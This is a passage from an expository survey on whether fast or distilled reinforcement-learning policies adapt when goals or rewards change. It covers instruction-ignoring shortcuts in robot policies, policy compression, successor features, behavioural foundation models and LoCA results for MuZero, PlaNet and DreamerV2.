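*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) apply the same bound to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. If H(G | S) is at most ε, the best policy that uses only the images has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses both inputs. Both papers conclude that training will tend to produce the policy that ignores the instruction, because that policy is simpler.

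The bound alone doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that ignoring the goal raises the loss only slightly, but a network that uses the words correctly has an equally low loss, and one that learned the meaning of "bowl" in earlier training might keep using it. Which solution training produces depends on the network and on how training starts. The argument in *APT* concerns a network whose action-producing part starts from random parameters.

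Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a robot policy on images alone, without instructions, using LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In the three groups of tasks where each scene goes with a single task, it succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a policy given instructions. In the fourth group, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. There the policy without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, and the one with instructions in 97.4%.

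The first policy never received any instructions, so the result concerns the data and doesn't show that ordinary robot policies ignore their instructions. It does mean that a high score in the first three groups is almost no evidence that a policy follows instructions. The instructions probably carried some information in two larger and more varied collections of demonstrations, where Lian and colleagues report losses of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, though the first is over 60% higher.

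*PerturBot* (2026) notes that extra demonstrations preserve the shortcut if they have the same structure. For example, more recordings of the mug on the counter would leave H(G | S) at 0. *PerturBot* instead adds decoy objects away from the path of the robot's arm. The recorded movement is still correct, so nobody has to repeat the demonstration, but the most eye-catching object in view no longer reliably indicates what to do.

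A student can learn to ignore a number as easily as it can ignore words. We could give the student in the hall an extra input showing how much A is currently worth. If A was worth 4 throughout training, a student that ignores this input fits the data perfectly, and may still go left when the input changes to 1.

### Policies with limited information

In psychology, policy compression means something different from making a network smaller. It refers to how little an agent's actions depend on its situation. Lai, Gershman and colleagues (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this dependence by the mutual information between states and actions, which they call policy complexity:

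I(S; A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / P(a) ]

P(s) is how often state s occurs, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. Someone who presses the same key whatever appears on the screen has a policy complexity of 0. A small network can have high policy complexity, so Rusu and colleagues' smallest student networks may not be compressed in this sense.

The theory assumes that a brain can use only a limited amount of information about the state when it selects an action. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes it as an application of rate-distortion theory, which deals with the best use of a channel of limited capacity. The policy that earns the most reward within the limit is

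π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(β Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action in that state, and β is larger when the agent has more capacity. Without the factor P(a), this would be the ordinary softmax. With it, the agent leans towards whatever it does most often, and the lean is strongest when β is small.

Adding a lamp to the hall shows how strong the effect is. On nine days out of ten, the lamp is green and the left door gives a reward of 1. On the tenth day, it is red and the right door gives a reward of 1. The wrong door gives nothing. With β = 3, an ordinary softmax agent goes left on a red day about 5% of the time, while the best compressed agent with the same β does so about 45% of the time. If β is below 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), the best compressed policy ignores the lamp and always goes left, which is correct on 90% of days.

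If we think of the lamp as a signal of the current goal, a limited agent has an obvious reason to stop attending to it when the goal seldom changes. The agent then processes less information on every choice and loses reward only on the rare occasions when the goal is different.

The bias can also make the agent repeat old choices after it has learned the new values. In the hall without the lamp, suppose A is now worth 1, B is worth 2, β is 1 and the agent has gone left 90% of the time. If P(a) still reflects those past choices, the agent goes left 77% of the time, whereas an ordinary softmax agent would go left 27% of the time. This looks like the cached-value agent's failure, even though the values here are up to date. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory of habits as repetition would also predict this persistence.

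Lai and colleagues tested the theory on 200 people online. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each picture, normally with two seconds to respond, and received feedback after every press. The experimenters varied how often each picture appeared and how many pictures shared a correct key, but kept average reward equal across the conditions they compared. People were biased towards the keys they pressed most often, and more so when several pictures had the same best key. Time pressure strengthened this bias and made their choices depend less on the picture. Models without a penalty for policy complexity could not account for these results. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* fits the same formula to the choices of mice that turned a wheel to report where a pattern had appeared.

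Participants in Lai and colleagues' experiment had the same goal throughout, which was to make as many correct responses as possible. The results are good evidence for a bias towards frequent actions, but the experiment included no devaluation. It therefore didn't test whether the people with the simplest policies would also have been the slowest to react if a correct response had stopped being rewarded.

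The model by Han and colleagues has a limit of this kind inside one network. A KL term penalises differences between the network's habitual intention, which ignores the goal, and its goal-directed one. This trains the habit to resemble goal-directed behaviour, but it also keeps the goal-directed intention close to the habit when the network searches for how to reach a goal. The agent acts on an average of the two intentions, each weighted by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty. If σ is 0.1 for the habitual intention and 0.3 for the goal-directed one, the weights are 100 and about 11. The goal-directed intention makes up only 10% of the average, so a new goal may barely change what the agent does.

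### Students and teachers under a new goal

The calculation for the hall suggests comparing a planner with a student distilled from it after the reward changes, when the planner has been given the new reward but the student has had no further training. No such comparison has turned up for games, control tasks or distilled diffusion policies, though one may exist. The published studies compare students with their teachers on the task both were trained for.

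*Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in subject. A diffusion planner refines random noise step by step into a sequence of future states, which is effective but slow. The paper's method, Habi, trains a small network to reproduce the planner's actions from the current state alone. It also trains a critic to predict how good each decision is, using the value estimates that came with the planner. To act, the small network proposes several actions, typically five, and the critic picks one.

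The table compares Habi with Diffusion Veteran, which scored highest among the diffusion planners in each group of tasks and was Habi's teacher in the two-dimensional maze. It also includes a student that Lu and colleagues trained by ordinary imitation of the planner. Scores are averages on a standard benchmark, and speeds are decisions per second on a laptop processor.

| Tasks | Planner's score | Habi's score | Ordinary student's score | Planner's speed | Habi's speed |
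|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running | 83.5 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 1,329.7 |
| Kitchen manipulation | 83.8 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 2.7 | 385.7 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 83.2 | 80.3 | 61.0 | 0.7 | 908.3 |
| Two-dimensional maze | 163.6 | 164.5 | 159.9 | 2.8 | 1,532.6 |

Lu and colleagues call their fast policy, Habi, habitual because it acts without considering outcomes. Psychologists would use a devaluation test to decide whether behavior is habitual, but these experiments don't include one, since the tasks and rewards stay the same. Habi's high scores show that it is a good copy for the original goals.

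Habi's critic would probably be a problem if the goal moved, because its values are for the original reward. The fast policy relies on those values in some tasks. Without the critic, Habi's average for the four-legged robot falls from 80.3 to 65.4, and its score in one large maze falls from 65.2 to 3.8. If the target moved to another corner, the critic would still give higher values to actions that lead to the old corner.

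The missing comparison would be most informative for students that take the goal as an input, or for a student like Habi if someone replaced only its critic. The planner that teaches Habi, Diffusion Veteran, also uses a learned value function, which would need replacing too. If only the task's reward changed, teacher and student might both go to the old target.

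## Which fast policies can follow a new goal without retraining?

The distilled student in the hall kept choosing the left door because it had copied its teacher's choices without the reasons for them. Four other designs for fast policies can respond to some new goals without further training of their networks, though none can follow every change. The policy can take the goal as an input, or store where its actions lead separately from what the outcomes are worth. Engineers can also have a second network choose among the policy's suggestions, or train the policy to imitate a learner instead of an expert.

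### The goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), chooses an action based on both the state and the goal. To train one in the hall, we would reward it for reaching whichever goal is given as input, A or B. After training, we can change the input from A to B, and the frozen network moves right, toward B, at its next choice without any search.

The robot doesn't need a successful attempt at every goal. If it sets out for one corner of a room and ends up in another, the record still shows how to reach the corner where it ended up. Trainers often relabel such records with the place the robot reached.

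In the hall, however, a goal-conditioned policy doesn't respond when A's value falls. Its input specifies only a destination, so "reach A" is the same input whether A is worth 4 or 1. A person or another system has to determine that B is now better and change the input. The policy may also fail on goals unlike those in its training, and it may learn to ignore the goal input if the goal can always be inferred from the scene.

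### Storing outcomes apart from their values

An agent with successor features stores predictions of which outcomes it will meet, and keeps them apart from what those outcomes are worth. It multiplies the two when it has to act:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) wᵢ

Here ψᵢ(s, a) is how much of outcome i the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and wᵢ is the worth of that outcome. In the hall, the agent predicts (1, 0) for the left door and (0, 1) for the right door, with A first and B second. The weights are (4, 2), so the left door is worth 4 and the right door is worth 2. The visit to A's room changes the weights to (1, 2). Back in the hall, the agent calculates 1 for the left door and 2 for the right, and takes the right door the first time it chooses.

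When outcomes are further away, the predictions have to take account of the delay. Carvalho and colleagues describe the simplest version, the successor representation, which predicts discounted visits to each state:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in s′ and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a room that the agent will enter once, three steps from now, counts as 0.9² = 0.81. The agent computes a state's value by multiplying each of these numbers by the corresponding reward and adding the results. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has stored M can therefore recompute all its values immediately after any change in reward.

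An agent can learn M from experience with nearly the same update rule as for cached values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain how a brain could get some of the benefits of planning from simpler learning mechanisms. A rat that has stored the prediction "pressing leads to pellets" will press less as soon as pellets lose their value, even if it never simulates the consequences of pressing. Passing the devaluation test therefore shows that the animal's behaviour depends on the outcome's current value, but not that the animal plans.

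In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to learn both the features and the predictions from images. Their agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze for a reward of 1. They then raised the reward to 3 and updated only the weights w. The agent's value estimate for the far corner of the maze quickly reached its new level. But the goal hadn't moved, so the agent had no reason to change course. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have switched to a better goal elsewhere.

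### When the rooms exchange outcomes

Now let A and B keep their original values of 4 and 2 but trade places. The experimenter places the agent in each room so that it can see what is there. A planner uses this information to go right, where A now is. The agent with successor features still predicts that the left door leads to A, so it goes left and collects 2. Its learning rule corrects the prediction for a door only after the agent has gone through that door.

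Experience on the left may not be enough to correct the mistake. If each trip moves the predictions for the left door a tenth of the way towards the truth, its stored value after n trips is 2 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ. This stays above 2, which is still the stored value of the right door. An agent that chooses the door with the higher stored value will therefore keep going left unless something else, such as random exploration, leads it to try the right door.

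Which changes the agent can follow depends on the features its designer chooses. So far each feature has stood for an outcome. If each one stood for a room instead, the exchange would change what the rooms are worth, and the visits would update the weights to (2, 4). The agent would then go right immediately. It would still fail if a builder rerouted the doors so that the left one led to the right-hand room.

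Successor features can fail even when only the rewards change, because they predict what will happen if the agent keeps following its old policy. Suppose the left door leads to a reward of 4, and the right door leads to a second choice, between B (worth 2) and C (worth 0). The agent has always planned to take B there. If C's value rises to 10, the best plan is to go right and take C. But the stored prediction for the right door includes only B, so the agent values that door at 2 (ignoring discounting) and goes left.

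One remedy, generalized policy improvement, stores predictions for several policies and takes the action with the highest predicted value under any of them. If one of the stored policies leads to C, its prediction gives the right-hand door a value of 10 and the agent goes right. If none does, the agent still goes left.

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people show the same asymmetry between changed rewards and changed transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, and each sequence led to a different reward. In the next phase, the sequences began at the second stimulus. In the reward condition, the experimenters kept the stimuli the same but swapped the two rewards. In the transition condition, they swapped the third stimuli and kept each one paired with its original reward.

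Participants then said which of the two starting stimuli they preferred. They hadn't seen either since the change, so they had to combine the new information with what they had learned earlier. In both conditions, the sequence that used to end with the larger reward now ended with the smaller one, so a planner would reverse its preference in both. An agent with only cached values would reverse in neither, and one with only a successor representation would reverse only in the reward condition.

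People found it harder to adjust when the transitions had changed. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this difficulty as evidence that human behaviour relies on successor predictions, and quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of it as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". People did not fail completely, though, so they may combine stored predictions with some planning. An ordinary devaluation test would miss this kind of habit because it changes only the outcome's value.

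### One network for many rewards

Forward-backward representations combine stored predictions with a goal input. The agent learns a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z. One network, F, summarises where an action leads if the agent then follows policy z. Another, B, summarises each state the agent might reach. Training adjusts them until their product approximates the discounted visits to every state:

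M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. The data record movements through the environment and need no rewards. When someone supplies a reward function R, the value of an action is the sum of the predicted visits, each multiplied by its reward:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) R(s′)

The sum on the right doesn't depend on the current state or action, so the agent can compute it once and use the result as z. The same numbers therefore describe the reward and select the policy. After that, each action takes only a pass or two through the networks. F takes z as an input, so its predictions change with the goal. In the example with C, the agent could predict that it would take C after going right, provided training had covered policies of that kind.

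Researchers call agents like this behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them as agents that, after reward-free training in a fixed environment, immediately produce near-optimal policies for a broad family of rewards with no extra learning or planning. The new reward can be given as examples instead of a formula. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds z by linear regression on states with known rewards. In the hall, the rewards seen in the two rooms would be enough to find z without going through the left door again, which counts as immediate sensitivity by the definition used here.

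The main limit is what the features can express. By the formula in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the learned values belong to the reward

R_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z

which is the closest linear fit to the true reward that B allows. If B gives the same numbers for A's room and B's room, and both rooms are equally common in the data, the fit assigns them the same reward. True rewards of 1 and 2 both become 1.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer either door.

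*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) examines a simple way to learn features, which is to train a network to predict the features of the next state. These features tend to collapse, so that different states get similar features, and the agent then performs poorly on new rewards. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct made the method competitive with more complicated ones.

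A fast policy may be able to follow only a narrow range of rewards. BFM-Zero is a forward-backward controller for humanoid robots, and its network B receives only the robot's own joint positions, body positions and velocities. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) reports that the controller therefore cannot express rewards involving a door, a cube, a shutter or contact forces. An operator can reward the robot for a posture but not for opening a door, even though the controller might already have the physical skill to open one.

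These agents also depend on the environment staying as it was in training. If the doors in the hall led to different rooms, F would still predict the old ones.

### Choosing among a fast policy's proposals

A fast policy with no information about the new goal can still be useful if something else makes the final choice. Habi, the compressed diffusion planner, has one network that proposes options and a critic that chooses among them. Engineers could replace the critic when the reward changes and leave the proposing network unchanged, but Lu and colleagues never tested Habi with a changed reward.

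Even a perfect new critic can only choose from the actions it receives. If the network proposes the newly correct action with probability p, then N independent proposals include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.02, Habi's usual five proposals include the action only 9.6% of the time. A hundred proposals include it 87% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 149. The distilled student in the hall still gives the right door a 12% chance, so five proposals would include that door 47% of the time. If we had trained the student on the sharpened probabilities that Rusu and colleagues used, the right door's probability would be below 0.0001, and even a hundred proposals would include it less than 1% of the time.

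Habi's training probably makes unusual actions rarer. The planner generates a batch of candidate actions and picks the best, and the small network learns to reproduce only that one. When Lu and colleagues plotted both systems' actions in the two-dimensional maze, Habi's were more concentrated than the planner's. This helps with the original task, but the rejected candidates may include the actions that a new goal requires.

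Generating more proposals can also make performance worse. In one medium-sized maze, the four-legged robot scored 92.1 with a single proposal, 88.8 with five and 64.7 with a hundred. But in a large maze, the score rose from 65.2 with five proposals to 72.9 with twenty. The critic picks the action with the highest estimate, and a larger batch is more likely to contain an action it badly overestimates. This probably explains the drop in the medium-sized maze. Overestimation would be a particular problem under a new goal, when the critic has to evaluate actions the old policy rarely took.

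*ABI* (2026) presents a critic that doesn't need retraining for each reward. It learns from unlabelled data to predict the features, rather than the rewards, that follow a short series of actions. Once someone specifies a reward, the critic can score proposals from many different frozen policies. It can also adjust a proposal step by step to raise its score.

However, the method learns its predictions from the behaviour in the data, so it predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed actions and then continued with that behaviour. If the new goal also requires different behaviour later, the critic may undervalue the right first step, as in the example with C.

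### Distilling the learning procedure

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which copies the learning process itself, whereas ordinary distillation copies a teacher that has finished learning. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents on many tasks, from their first attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the long record of states, actions and rewards before it. To predict well, the transformer has to reproduce how a learner improves as rewards come in. On a new task, its weights stay fixed, but its behaviour improves as the record of its own attempts grows.

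In the hall example, the training records would come from many versions of the hall, some with A worth more and some with B worth more. A student that tried both doors and settled on the better one would fit these records much better than a student that always went left. If A's value later fell to 1, the first student might still go left once or twice before switching. That would be relearning, but it could take far fewer trips than the eleven the cached-value agent needed.

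A related method trains a transformer to choose the best action directly from a record of exploration. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used it to study what such a network computes. They trained a three-layer transformer on 5 × 5 grids and on branching mazes to give the best action from a starting position, using a record collected by a separate exploring policy. They then froze its weights and tested it in environments where the reward was in a new place and every position looked different from anything in training.

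In the grids, the network performed nearly at its best when the record contained just one encounter with the reward. Standard cached-value learners did worse, even when trained on the same record until they stopped improving. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

Fang and Rajan found no sign of a search along the route, although the behavior looks like planning. A planner would need information about the steps between the start and the reward, but the network still chose correctly when they blocked its access to those steps at the moment of choice. The network had apparently arranged the grid positions on an internal map, and it computed the direction from its current position to the reward and moved that way.

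In the branching mazes, the network used a different shortcut. The largest maze had 127 positions, and going deeper into a branch was the best move at only six of them. The network marked the steps in its record that lay on the path to the reward, and looked up these marks when it had to act. If it found none for its current position, it moved back towards the entrance.

The network got the right answer before it had acted in the new environment, so it did not relearn by trial and error. But the reward stayed in one place throughout each record. Fang and Rajan didn't test records in which the reward moves from one corner to another, which would be closer to a goal revision. The marks on the path to the reward are stored results, and they could go out of date as cached values do. Both strategies also exploit regularities of the training environments. For example, a policy that simply heads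 toward the reward would probably fail in a grid with walls across it.

### What a flexible policy must contain

Fang and Rajan's network shows that an agent can be flexible without planning in any familiar way. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals, including one with a fast policy, must contain knowledge of what its actions do.

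Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions deterministically.

A simple goal is met when certain states or actions occur now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. So δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's probability of success can fall short of a perfect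 agent's.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the policy with different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 for goals of depth 10 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. The agent can still miss rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times P.

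The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the left door sticks, and opens on 70% of attempts. We ask the agent either to ring a bell and then get through on at most k of 100 attempts, or to skip the bell and get through on more than k. The agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. A competent agent takes the bet it is more likely to win, so it switches from skipping the bell to ringing it when k is near 70. We can work out the door's probability of opening from the value of k at which the agent switches. The full proof needs only n goals of this sort, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of that depth.

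Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the assumption about failure rates. They generated one random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. Still, the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

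Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets at random, with equal odds, would always get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the full state, but in that case an agent with unlimited time can meet the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first action. He notes that the result might be false if slow success counted for less, so it supports claims about agents that must act quickly less strongly.

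The theorem doesn't apply to agents with only short-range goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state, even if its policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. The hall with two doors is a task of this kind, so success there is no evidence of a world model. The theorem also doesn't cover a student distilled for a single goal, because the student isn't competent at a range of goals.

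Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and someone could extract a world model from it with the right queries. But the table could not respond to a reward that none of its listed goals expressed. An agent can therefore contain all the information it needs to adapt to a new reward and still not change its behavior.

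## Do reinforcement-learning agents adapt when a reward changes?

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, three well-known reinforcement-learning agents, adapted poorly to a changed reward when researchers tested them between 2020 and 2022. All three learn a model of their environment and plan with it, yet they did not cope with the change as easily as the planner in the hall. The researchers used the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, the closest engineering counterpart of outcome devaluation.

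### The LoCA test

The rewards in the hall with two doors came from the LoCA test. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) modelled this test on experiments that detect planning in people and animals. In Phase 1, the agent can start anywhere and learns to head for the end point T1, worth 4, instead of T2, worth 2. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in the closed zone around T1. In Phase 3, the agent can again start anywhere.

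Phase 2 has the same purpose as making a rat ill away from the lever. Even if it lasts for thousands of training steps, an agent that then heads for T2 from distant starting points shows immediate sensitivity to the changed reward.

To measure behaviour, the experimenters periodically freeze the agent's weights and let it act. This works like an extinction test because the agent can't learn from the reward if it reaches T1.

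### From regret to pass or fail

Van Seijen and colleagues scored agents only in Phase 3. They started each evaluation roughly midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which the agent reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

Here Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose Δ is 1,000 and an agent reaches T2 in none of the episodes at the first evaluation, half at the second and all of them from then on. Its regret is 1,500. An agent that worked out the new best route during Phase 2 has a regret of 0.

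The table shows results, in thousands of training steps, for simple agents in a 25-by-4 grid. Some agents learned the new task from scratch, and others went through Phases 1 and 2 first. Sarsa is a standard method that learns cached values from experience without a model.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, learning at a tenth of the rate | 78.8 | 0 |
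| Model with one value update per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The slow-learning planner did far worse than Sarsa trained from scratch, yet its LoCA regret was 0. LoCA regret can therefore detect planning even in an agent that learns slowly.

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games by searching with a learned model. They used a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, at almost zero speed. Across six settings, MuZero's LoCA regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Doubling the amount of search before each move made little difference. PlaNet never learned to solve the task, so it received no score.

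Wan and colleagues argue that MuZero's score is not evidence of partial success, even though it adapted faster than Sarsa in every setting. Agents accumulate regret in Phase 3, while they are getting fresh experience of the whole environment. One agent may therefore beat another because it represents the states better or explores more efficiently, neither of which requires a model.

The score also depends on where the evaluations start and on the time limit. In an environment with random movements, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at T1 by chance, which gives it a regret above 0.

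Wan and colleagues replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail judgement. They compare the agent's average return from starting points throughout the environment with the best possible return. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and fails if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never masters Phase 1, they make no judgement. Phase 3 becomes an optional check that can identify agents that couldn't learn the new task from any amount of experience. This version is easier to interpret, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that narrowly misses the threshold from one that doesn't change at all.

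### Why an agent with a model can fail

Wan and colleagues compared three small agents in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned a model and mastered Phase 1 about equally fast, but only one passed the test of adapting to a changed reward.

Each agent stores a value V(s) for every state and updates one of these values at each step. With a model that predicts one step ahead, the update is

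V(s) ← maxₐ [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where r̂ is the predicted reward, p̂ is the predicted probability of each next state, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The agent mb-1-r applies this update to a state picked at random from the whole grid. Its close relative mb-1-c applies it only to the state it is currently in. The remaining agent, mb-2-r, picks states at random but uses a model that predicts two steps ahead. In Phase 2, only mb-1-r found the new best policy.

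A short corridor shows how mb-1-c fails. Suppose the squares x₃, x₂ and x₁ lead to a square z inside the zone, one step from T1. With γ = 0.9, the values after Phase 1 are 4 for z, 3.6 for x₁, 3.24 for x₂ and 2.92 for x₃. In Phase 2, the value of z falls to 1, but the other values don't change because the agent never leaves the zone.

We place mb-1-c at x₁ and freeze its learning. Moving to z is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving back to x₂ is worth 0.9 × 3.24 ≈ 2.9, so it moves back. At x₂, x₁ still looks best because of its old value, so mb-1-c returns to x₁ and keeps moving between the two squares until the episode ends.

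In contrast, mb-1-r also updates squares it isn't visiting. Its value for x₁ drops to about 2.9, then its value for x₂ drops, and after enough updates the route to T2 looks better from most of the grid.

The trouble with mb-2-r is that its predictions depend on the old policy. During Phase 1, the model learned where the agent ends up two steps after each action. The agent chose the second of those steps itself, and by the end of Phase 1 it nearly always stepped towards T1. If it considers moving from x₂ to x₃, the model predicts that it will be back at x₂ one step later. Moving away from T1 seems to lead nowhere, so the agent can't find the route to T2 by planning. (Successor features can fail for a similar reason.)

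Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect. When they lengthened a model's predictions from one step to two and then five, its regret when learning from scratch fell from 43,000 steps to 40,300 and then 34,500. Its LoCA regret rose from 1,700 to 24,900 and then 34,800. Choosing the model that learned a single task fastest would therefore mean choosing the five-step model, whose earlier training did not help at all after the change.

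Sarsa has no model and didn't adapt in Phase 2, but its average return was higher than that of mb-1-c or mb-2-r. It followed its old policy to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the other two agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. If we had ranked the agents by return alone, we might have wrongly concluded that Sarsa adapted better.

Wan and colleagues think MuZero fails partly for the same reason as mb-1-c, because it too updates values only for the states it visits. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that predictions tied to the old policy may be responsible. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on comparisons with much simpler agents.

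### Stale memories in PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet and DreamerV2 both learn a model from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions when it has to act, while DreamerV2 uses its model beforehand to train a fast policy on imagined experience.

Wan and colleagues tested both agents on a simulated arm made of two connected bars, which has to keep its tip on one of two targets. Neither adapted in Phase 2. To find out why, they mapped the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted for different arm positions.

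These agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train the model on random samples from it. Early in Phase 2, the buffer is full of records in which T1 is worth 4, so the model overestimates T1's reward. In the same task, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* reports that the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2, when the true reward was 1. With these old records still in the buffer, both agents also did badly in Phase 3.

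Wan and colleagues then emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This time DreamerV2's model learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions for everywhere else became wrong. The agent was confined to the zone around T1, so the model no longer trained on data from other places. Neural networks often lose earlier learning in this way, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

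PlaNet's failure shows that an agent can plan when it acts and still fail to adapt if it plans with the wrong rewards. DreamerV2's fast policy has the same problem indirectly, because it learns from the model's predictions.

The difficulty seems to come largely from the neural networks. Wan and colleagues also built a simpler agent, adaptive linear Dyna, whose model can change its predictions for one part of the environment with little effect on the rest. This agent came close to the best return in Phase 2 of Mountain Car, but a version with neural networks did not. When they trained that version's model even longer in Phase 2, the model eventually forgot T2's reward completely.

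### Two repairs

The replay-buffer study changed which records the agent discards. When an ordinary buffer is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. The new buffer instead limits how many records it keeps from each neighbourhood of states, and discards the oldest record near the new one. New records of T1 therefore replace old records of T1, and the records of T2 remain. To learn which states are neighbours, the agent first explores at random and trains a separate network to place states close together if they are one action apart.

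With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best return in Phase 2 of the arm task. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes. A neural-network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car with about 30,000 stored records, but failed with an ordinary buffer that held all 4.5 million.

In a small grid world, agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2 but then got worse. For a while, their buffers held many new records of T1 and enough old records of the rest of the grid. As the old records disappeared, the agents forgot the areas outside T1. An experimenter who evaluated them only once, while their returns were high, would have concluded that they could adapt.

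Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model as well as the memory. Their agent first explores and groups states by reward. In these tasks it always found three groups, which were T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own list of records and its own part of the network for predicting reward. When the agent meets a reward unlike those it has seen, it clears the old records for that group and retrains only that group's part of the network.

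These agents passed in Mountain Car, the small grid world and both versions of the arm task, and adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer. They also did well when rewards varied randomly around their averages and when the zone around T1 became slippery in Phase 2. The more efficient of the two designs used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

Both repairs are closely suited to the test. The reward changes once, in one small area, and the agent can easily explore the whole environment beforehand. The arm also needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. According to the replay-buffer study, tasks with longer routes may need better planning as well as better memory. Partial models are also limited because they rely on differences in reward to divide up the environment. If T1 and T2 had been worth the same during the first exploration, the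 agent might have grouped them together.

These results are from 2020 to 2024, and newer agents may do better. A brief search found no LoCA results for DreamerV3 (2023) or later agents. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3, but they compare against agents from the replay-buffer study, which used DreamerV2.

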